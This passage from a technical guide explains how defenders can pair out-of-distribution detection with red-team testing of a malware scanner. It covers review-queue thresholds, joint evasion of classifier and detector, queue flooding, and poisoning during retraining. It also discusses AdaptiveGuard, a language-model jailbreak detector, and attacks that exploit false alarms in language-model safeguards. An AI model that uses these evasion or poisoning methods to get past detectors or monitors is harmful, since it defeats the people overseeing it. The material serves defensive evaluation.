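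The argument also doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs that didn't start as ordinary ones. Step 2 needs an ordinary input x nearby for the search to find, and a malicious program written from scratch may not have one. Detecting such programs could be easier than robust classification if they differ from legitimate software as clearly as textures differ from traffic signs. It could also be harder, because the attacker has many more inputs to choose from and isn't limited to a distance of ε.

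## How can defenders combine detection with adversarial testing?

An OOD detector that fails against an informed attacker can still be useful in a larger system. It gives the attacker a second obstacle and can refer doubtful inputs to people, who make different mistakes than a neural network does. How much this helps depends on how the parts behave together, which researchers have seldom tested. Karunanayake and colleagues note that research on OOD detection has traditionally been separate from research on adversarial robustness.

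A defender can test the whole system in five steps. Suppose a company's malware scanner handles a million files a day, about 100 of them malicious. A classifier blocks the files it labels as malware. An OOD detector checks the rest and refers unfamiliar ones to staff, who decide whether to release them.

### Step 1: Set the threshold by what staff can review

At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector sends staff about 50,000 ordinary files a day. Assuming each review takes five minutes, that is about 4,170 hours of work, or nearly 700 people reviewing for six hours each. At 0.1%, the detector sends 1,000 files, which take 14 people about 83 hours in total. A company that can spare 14 reviewers therefore has to set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of scores for ordinary files. It also has to measure the detector's misses at that threshold, because the detector will miss more attacks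 at 0.1% than at 5%.

Many companies could review much less. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *DRMD*, put an average company's capacity at 80 files a day, roughly one person's work at five minutes each. They take the figure from Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), who simulated expert review using 1.1 million files submitted over two and a half years in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*. At a 0.5% false-positive rate, their detector caught 72% of malware with no reviews, 77% with 10 reviews a day and 89% with 80.

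Most of that benefit came from retraining the classifier each week on the reviewers' labels, so a small team can improve decisions about files it never opens. But only about 1,200 files arrived each day, and 80 reviews might achieve less if there were a million.

A threshold this high is hard to estimate. If the company has 10,000 ordinary files for calibration, only ten of them lie above the 99.9th percentile. Chance alone could leave the true queue between about 500 and 1,700 files a day. With a million calibration files, the range narrows to about 940 to 1,060.

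Defenders also have to calibrate on files the model did not train on. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to label prompts safe or unsafe. Their detector flags a prompt as unfamiliar if its Mahalanobis distance from both the safe and the unsafe training prompts exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training prompts' distances, so about 1% of familiar prompts should have exceeded it.

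In the test, the detector caught 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds, with a precision of 96.8%. That works out to about 33 false alarms among the 954 familiar prompts, or 3.5%. If the scanner's false-positive rate were also 3.5 times too high, it would send 3,500 files a day to staff who can review 1,000.

An acceptable overall rate can also hide unfair treatment of unusual but legitimate users. Suppose 2,000 of the million files come from small developers who use an uncommon programming tool, and the detector flags 300 of them. Their false-positive rate is 15%, while everyone else's is about 0.07%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a bound that shows how far this could go:

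rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + distance between P and Q,

where P is the training distribution, Q is the distribution of a group's inputs, and the distance runs from 0 to 1. If a group's inputs never resemble the training data, the distance is 1 and the bound allows the system to reject all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that unevenly spread rejections can be harmful, and they prefer collecting more varied training data in such cases, even at greater expense. The company should therefore measure the false-positive rate separately for each group of senders it can identify.

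Better algorithms can't entirely remove these drawbacks. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that abstention involves a tradeoff between ordinary performance and adversarial robustness, whichever algorithm decides which inputs to refuse. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) points out that a classifier can avoid wrong answers by saying "don't know" so often that it becomes useless.

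### Can a system learn when to abstain?

Instead of using a fixed threshold, McFadden and colleagues trained a detector called DRMD by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. For each Android app, it can answer "harmless" or "malware", or reject the app and leave it to a person. The reward for an answer is

(time weight) × (10 for malware, 1 for harmless apps) × (+1 if right, −1 if wrong).

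The time weight starts at ½ and grows for newer apps, so the detector learns most from recent ones. If DRMD rejects an app, its reward depends on the answer it would otherwise have given. It receives a tenth of the penalty it avoided if that answer was wrong, and a penalty of ten times the reward it missed if that answer was right. There can also be a fixed penalty for rejecting.

The rule has a flaw. With no fee, a program that perfectly maximised this reward would never reject anything. Suppose DRMD would have called an early app harmless. If the app is malware, rejecting it scores 0.5 and calling it malware scores 5. If the app is harmless, the scores are −5 and −0.5. Calling the app malware is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to every other app. DRMD did learn to reject apps, presumably because its training was imperfect.

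The researchers trained DRMD on one year of apps and tested it on later years. They also tested a version without the reject action, which referred the apps it was least certain about each month. The table shows that version's average monthly F1 score on apps from 2022 and 2023, described by Drebin's features.

| Apps referred each month | No retraining | Retraining on 400 newly labelled apps a month |
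|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Referral and retraining both helped, and they helped most together. The referred apps presumably drop out of the F1 calculation, so some of the gain comes from removing the hardest cases. The referral budgets are also large. The collection contains roughly 4,400 apps a month, so 400 referrals are about 9% of them. At that rate, the scanner would refer 90,000 files a day. Even 50 referrals, which gained only two points, are about 1%, ten times the share that the scanner's staff can review.

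DRMD with the reject action beat the best standard detector in 11 of 12 tests without retraining, when both could refer the same number of apps, but learning when to reject added less than this result suggests. On the apps in the table, with no penalty for rejecting, DRMD scored 0.65 with about 80 rejections a month, while the simpler version scored 0.64 with 100 referrals. With a small penalty, DRMD scored 0.67 with 53 rejections, but on an older collection with the same features it did no better than the simpler version. Each result came from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

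DRMD also determines the length of the queue. With no penalty for rejection, it rejected 80 apps a month in one test and 655 in another, where the features contained less information. A company with a fixed staff would still need to limit referrals. McFadden and colleagues also tested only natural drift. An attacker who knows the system refers uncertain cases can revise a file until the system classifies it as harmless with high confidence.

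### Step 2: Write near-OOD files into the scope

Defenders should tell the red team how far the files may be from the training data and which changes a real attacker could make. For the scanner, they might request 200 hostile files from four families, plus a set of harmless ones.

| Family | How the team makes it | Why the team includes it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Adds code from harmless programs to known malware | Familiar parts in an unfamiliar mixture |
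| B | Rebuilds known malware with an uncommon programming tool | Familiar behaviour with an unfamiliar structure |
| C | Writes a new malicious program | No original to compare it with |
| D | Revises programs like those in C until the scanner accepts them | An attacker who adapts to the whole system |
| Control | Collects legitimate programs from small developers | Unfamiliar files that staff should release |

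The team can measure how unusual each file is by comparing its score with the scores of ordinary files. Most of the hostile files should fall between the 95th and 99.99th percentiles, on both sides of the scanner's threshold. A few should be more typical, because attackers may also find errors among such files.

That measurement should not come only from the deployed classifier's features, because the classifier may ignore whatever makes a file unusual. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) gives an example in which the right label depends on only the first of two features, so the best classifier's output doesn't change when the second is 1,000 instead of its usual value near 0. The red team could instead compare how programs behave in a sandbox.

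The scope also needs rules about what an attacker could produce. In their tests on Windows malware, Yang, Lie and Papernot treated only 17 of 2,381 features as safe to change, and allowed those values only to increase. Even with these rules, the red team should build the modified files and check in a sandbox that they work.

Testing with old attack files isn't enough, because changing the classifier changes the attacks. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish adversarial drift from ordinary drift partly because adversarial drift depends on the deployed classifier. Attackers first learn how that classifier behaves and then look for its errors. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. The team making family D should therefore be allowed to query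 the scanner many times, and its report should give the number of queries.

### Step 3: Attack the classifier, detector and reviewers together

Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, the classifier misses 20% of attacks and the detector misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the joint evasion rate is

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

Six of the 100 hostile files a day would get through unreviewed. The classifier would miss another 14 that the detector flags. If reviewers recognise 90% of malware, they would release 1.4 of those, bringing the number that get through to 7.4 a day. The 90% is one of Miller and colleagues' assumptions for imperfect reviewers, who also wrongly condemned 5% of harmless files. At that rate, staff who review 1,000 harmless files a day would block about 50 of them.

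The weak point is the assumption that the two checks miss files independently. With the same two miss rates, anywhere from 0 to 20% of hostile files could evade both checks. Suppose 80 of the 100 hostile files are ordinary malware and the other 20 come from someone who tested them against the scanner.

| Source | Files | Classifier misses | Detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malware | 80 | 4 | 16 | 0.8 |
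| Engineered files | 20 | 16 | 14 | 11.2 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 30 | 12.0 |

The overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%, and the errors are independent within each row. But the joint evasion rate is 12%, twice the earlier estimate, because files that fool one part tend to fool the other. If every attacker engineered files this well, the rate would be 56%. These rates are hypothetical, but Gursoy and Mansard measured joint evasion of 86% to 99% when an attack on images targeted both parts.

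Yang, Lie and Papernot tested a malware classifier and a drift detector together. They assumed that the defender would have people inspect the 500 most unusual files collected in a month. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware harmless and the file was not among those 500. The attacker knew 10% of the training files, tried out attacks on models trained on those files, and looked for a single change that would work on all malware.

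The researchers tried two drift detectors. CADE trains a separate network, an autoencoder, to compress each file's features into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct them. Training also pulls files of the same class together in the compressed space. CADE scores a file against each class as

|d − m| / (b × m),

where d is the file's distance from the centre of the class, m is the median distance for the class's training files and b is a constant. The lowest score across classes is the file's drift score.

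The other detector, Transcendent, calculates the share of the predicted class's training files that fit that class no better than the new file does. It then multiplies that share by one minus the corresponding share for the other class. A file with shares of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.45, while one with shares of 0.02 and 0.01 scores about 0.02, and the lower score means the file looks far more unusual.

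Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. On Windows files, the attack's success rate rose from 77.7% at the smallest limit on changes to 100% at the two largest. Adding the CADE detector limited how large a change was useful to the attacker. Success could then fall once the changes became large enough, because very large feature values looked unlike anything in the training data.

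Transcendent was less helpful against large changes. When it used the same kind of autoencoder, it measured how far a file was from the boundary between harmless and malicious, so an unusual file far on the harmless side could look safe. When it used the malware classifier's own last layer instead, attacks on Windows files succeeded much more often. This supports giving the detector a separately trained representation of the data, though two detectors are too few to show a general rule.

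The experiment also favoured the defender in some ways. Staff inspected 500 of the 6,212 Windows files (8%) and 500 of the 4,103 Android apps (12%), compared with 0.1% for the scanner. The attacker aimed each change at one practice model and never at both parts at once. However, the researchers made the attack easier by changing lists of features instead of building working malware.

### Flooding the review queue

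An attacker can also overload the reviewers. Suppose someone sends the scanner 9,000 harmless but strange files a day. The queue grows to about 10,000, and staff can still review only 1,000. If they choose at random, each hostile file in the queue has about a 10% chance of being reviewed that day, so staff would see about one of the 14 hostile files that the detector flags.

The outcome depends on the company's rule for unreviewed files. If the scanner releases them, nearly 19 of the 100 hostile files get through, almost as many as with no detector. If it holds them, about 900 of the 1,000 ordinary files flagged each day have to wait, and the backlog grows by 9,000 a day. Causing that delay may be the attacker's only goal. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that attackers can similarly exploit false positives in language-model safeguards to block legitimate users.

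If a company reviews only the 500 strangest files, under a rule like Yang, Lie and Papernot's, an attacker could send 500 decoys that are stranger than the real malware and keep it from being reviewed. The researchers didn't test this attack. A company also can't assume that hostile files will reach its best analysts. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks on the component that assigns cases to experts, including one that steers extra work to a chosen expert. An attacker could use the same method to send malware to the least experienced reviewer.

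The company could limit each sender's share of the queue, though an attacker can open more accounts. It could also group near-identical files so that one review covers them all. Goldwasser and colleagues provide a reason to check accepted files in batches too. A classifier that judges each file separately can't detect that an attacker is exploiting the same error repeatedly, but a nightly check could find 200 similar files that resemble nothing in the training data. The nightly check would help against a large campaign but not against one file sent to one victim.

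The red team should try flooding on a copy of the system with real reviewers, who shouldn't know which files are part of the test. If they know, they may examine every file more carefully than usual.

### Step 4: Sort the failures by the part that missed them

Suppose the red team submits its 200 hostile files and gets these results.

| Result | Files | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked the file | 40 | Nothing |
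| Classifier and detector both missed it | 112 | Training data, or the features the detector uses |
| Detector flagged it, but nobody reviewed it in time | 8 | The queue |
| Reviewer released it | 6 | Reviewers' tools and training |
| Reviewer blocked it | 34 | The classifier, which missed it |

In total, 126 files (63%) got through. The joint evasion rate is 56%, and the other 14 files that got through revealed problems that testing the two models alone would have missed. The team chose the files deliberately, so neither percentage can be used to predict how often attacks will succeed in general.

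The next step is to check the detector's scores for the 112 files that both parts missed. Suppose 90 of them scored below the 95th percentile, even though the red team's independent measure had placed them above it. Lowering the threshold to allow a 5% false-positive rate would catch only the other 22 and add 49,000 reviews a day, so the company would do better to improve the detector. If most of the 112 had scored just below the current threshold, lowering it slightly and adding a few reviewers might have been enough.

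If the detector flags many legitimate control files from one group of developers, adding examples of their work to the training data may reduce the false alarms. It may also cause the detector to miss malware built with the same tools, so the team should test that malware again afterwards.

### Step 5: Retrain, recalibrate and keep some attacks unseen

The company can now add some of the successful attacks to the training data. It should leave out whole families, such as C and D, because a random selection from all four would put files very similar to the test files into training. The drift-adaptive malware detector that Li and colleagues tested became robust mainly to the attack it had trained on. Suppose retraining cuts the joint evasion rate from 56% to 8% on families A and B but only to 45% on C and D. The 45% is the better estimate of how often the next attacker would succeed. Once developers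 have used C and D to make decisions, the red team needs new families for the next test.

The test must also use only labels that existed at the time. Miller and colleagues found that detection without reviewers appeared to be 91% when they trained on labels collected months later, but was 72% with the labels available when the files arrived. Labels improve as antivirus companies discover what they missed, so training on later labels gives the detector information that a deployed scanner wouldn't have had.

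Retraining changes the scores, so the company has to reset the threshold with fresh ordinary files. To keep the false-positive rate very low, it needs enough recent labels. Li and colleagues gave their detector 500 labelled files a month because, with fewer, the threshold rose almost to the maximum score and made the detector unusable.

The company could retrain on a schedule or only when the data change. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues compared the two on Android malware in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026). One of their methods learns the normal range of a batch of 50 files and retrains if the ratio of outliers to other files changes by more than a set amount in a later batch. Retraining only after such changes was almost as accurate as retraining on every batch and needed fewer new models. But the task was to tell one malware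 family from another, and nobody was trying to evade the drift detector. An attacker could add files slowly enough to avoid triggering it, so occasional scheduled retraining is a sensible backup.

### Retraining on what the detector flags

AdaptiveGuard automates this step by updating itself when it flags an unfamiliar prompt. It changes only a small set of added parameters, to preserve what it learned earlier. The researchers simulated this process with 992 jailbreaks that the detector had already caught. For each kind of attack, they used up to about 50 prompts for updates and 50 others for testing. AdaptiveGuard typically reached its best performance on a new kind of attack after two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. When a single copy was trained on all ten attacks in sequence, it blocked every test prompt, and its performance on familiar prompts changed little in separate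 tests.

The speed is impressive, but every update in the simulation used a real attack. In real use, the system would also have to handle false alarms. Suppose a million prompts include 1,000 new attacks. At the detection rates in the test, the system would flag about 955 attacks and 35,000 familiar prompts. If it learned to treat everything it flagged as unsafe, about 97% of its updates would come from familiar prompts, most of them probably harmless. Someone would have to check the labels first, so staff time would again be a limit.

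The test couldn't show whether AdaptiveGuard had learned to recognise attacks or just unusual formats. One of the ten attacks was translation into Zulu, and all the Zulu prompts were harmful. A model could get a perfect score on these by blocking all Zulu, which would shut out everyone who speaks it. The training prompts were all under 100 characters, so a long, harmless question might also look unfamiliar. A better test would include harmless requests in every format used for an attack. Yang, Fu and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who tried to avoid detection or corrupt the updates.

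A system that retrains on unusual files is at serious risk of corrupted updates, because attackers can submit files for it to train on. In Yang, Lie and Papernot's poisoning test, the attacker added a pattern to harmless programs and uploaded them. The defender correctly labelled them harmless and trained on them, and the classifier learned to associate the pattern with harmless software. The attacker then added the same pattern to malware to help it evade detection.

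The attack's smallest pattern fooled the classifier on Windows files 85.5% of the time after the classifier had trained on 1,000 poisoned files, compared with 77.7% without poisoning. On Android apps, 4,000 poisoned files raised the smallest pattern's success rate from 72.1% to 87.8%. The poisoned files were correctly labelled, so accurate labelling alone can't prevent this attack. These results are close to a worst case, though, because all the files added in retraining came from the attacker.

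Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful when it also had to get past a drift detector that used an autoencoder. The autoencoder had to keep the poisoned files distinct to reconstruct them, and there wasn't enough room for them all near the centre of the harmless class. In one test on Windows files, their average distance from that centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as their number rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, the distance fell slightly instead, so defenders shouldn't count on this effect.

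The scanner's owner can limit how many training files come from any one source and keep a trusted test set that outsiders can't add to. Before releasing a new model, the red team can add common patterns from the latest training files to known malware and check whether the model now accepts it.

Sethi and Kantardzic describe a harder case, in which an attacker learns enough about the training data to make hostile samples look exactly like harmless ones. Retraining can't separate the two, so the defender has to find new features. They argue that a defender should try to prevent this even if ordinary evasion becomes slightly easier, because the system can recover from attacks it can still detect. This trade-off is reasonable for spam, where one missed message does little harm, but less attractive for malware, where a single miss could destroy a company's data.

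### Tolerating small changes while noticing unfamiliar files

Retraining also has to teach the classifier to give the same answer when someone slightly alters a known program, while teaching the detector to react to new programs. If one network does both jobs, training it for one can make it worse at the other.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *The Best of Both Worlds* that image classifiers trained to be unsure about images from unknown categories detected such images well, but some lost about 15% of their accuracy on familiar categories when the pictures contained even slight noise. They also proved that, for a common type of detector, a lower bound on the error for noisy familiar images rises as the network becomes less sure about unknown categories. The effect is strongest when familiar and unknown images are similar, which makes it a particular concern for near-OOD inputs.

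They train separate measures of uncertainty for the two jobs. In their tests, this method matched or beat the leading detectors without losing accuracy on noisy images. They tested it on noise and unfamiliar categories, so the results don't show how it would handle an attacker.

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) uses one classifier that can abstain to handle both unfamiliar inputs and small-perturbation attacks. Under certain assumptions, if someone alters a training example so that the classifier gets it wrong, with high probability either the classifier abstains or the change was larger than a calculated minimum. Like other certificates, this guarantee covers small edits but not programs written from scratch.

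For the scanner, the simplest approach is to train the classifier and the detector separately and give the detector some features that the classifier doesn't use. After each round of retraining, the red team can run two checks at the same threshold. First, slightly altered copies of known programs should keep their labels without filling the review queue. Second, the detector should still flag files from families left out of training. If a new model does better on one check but worse on the other, the company can keep the old model until the developers fix the problem.
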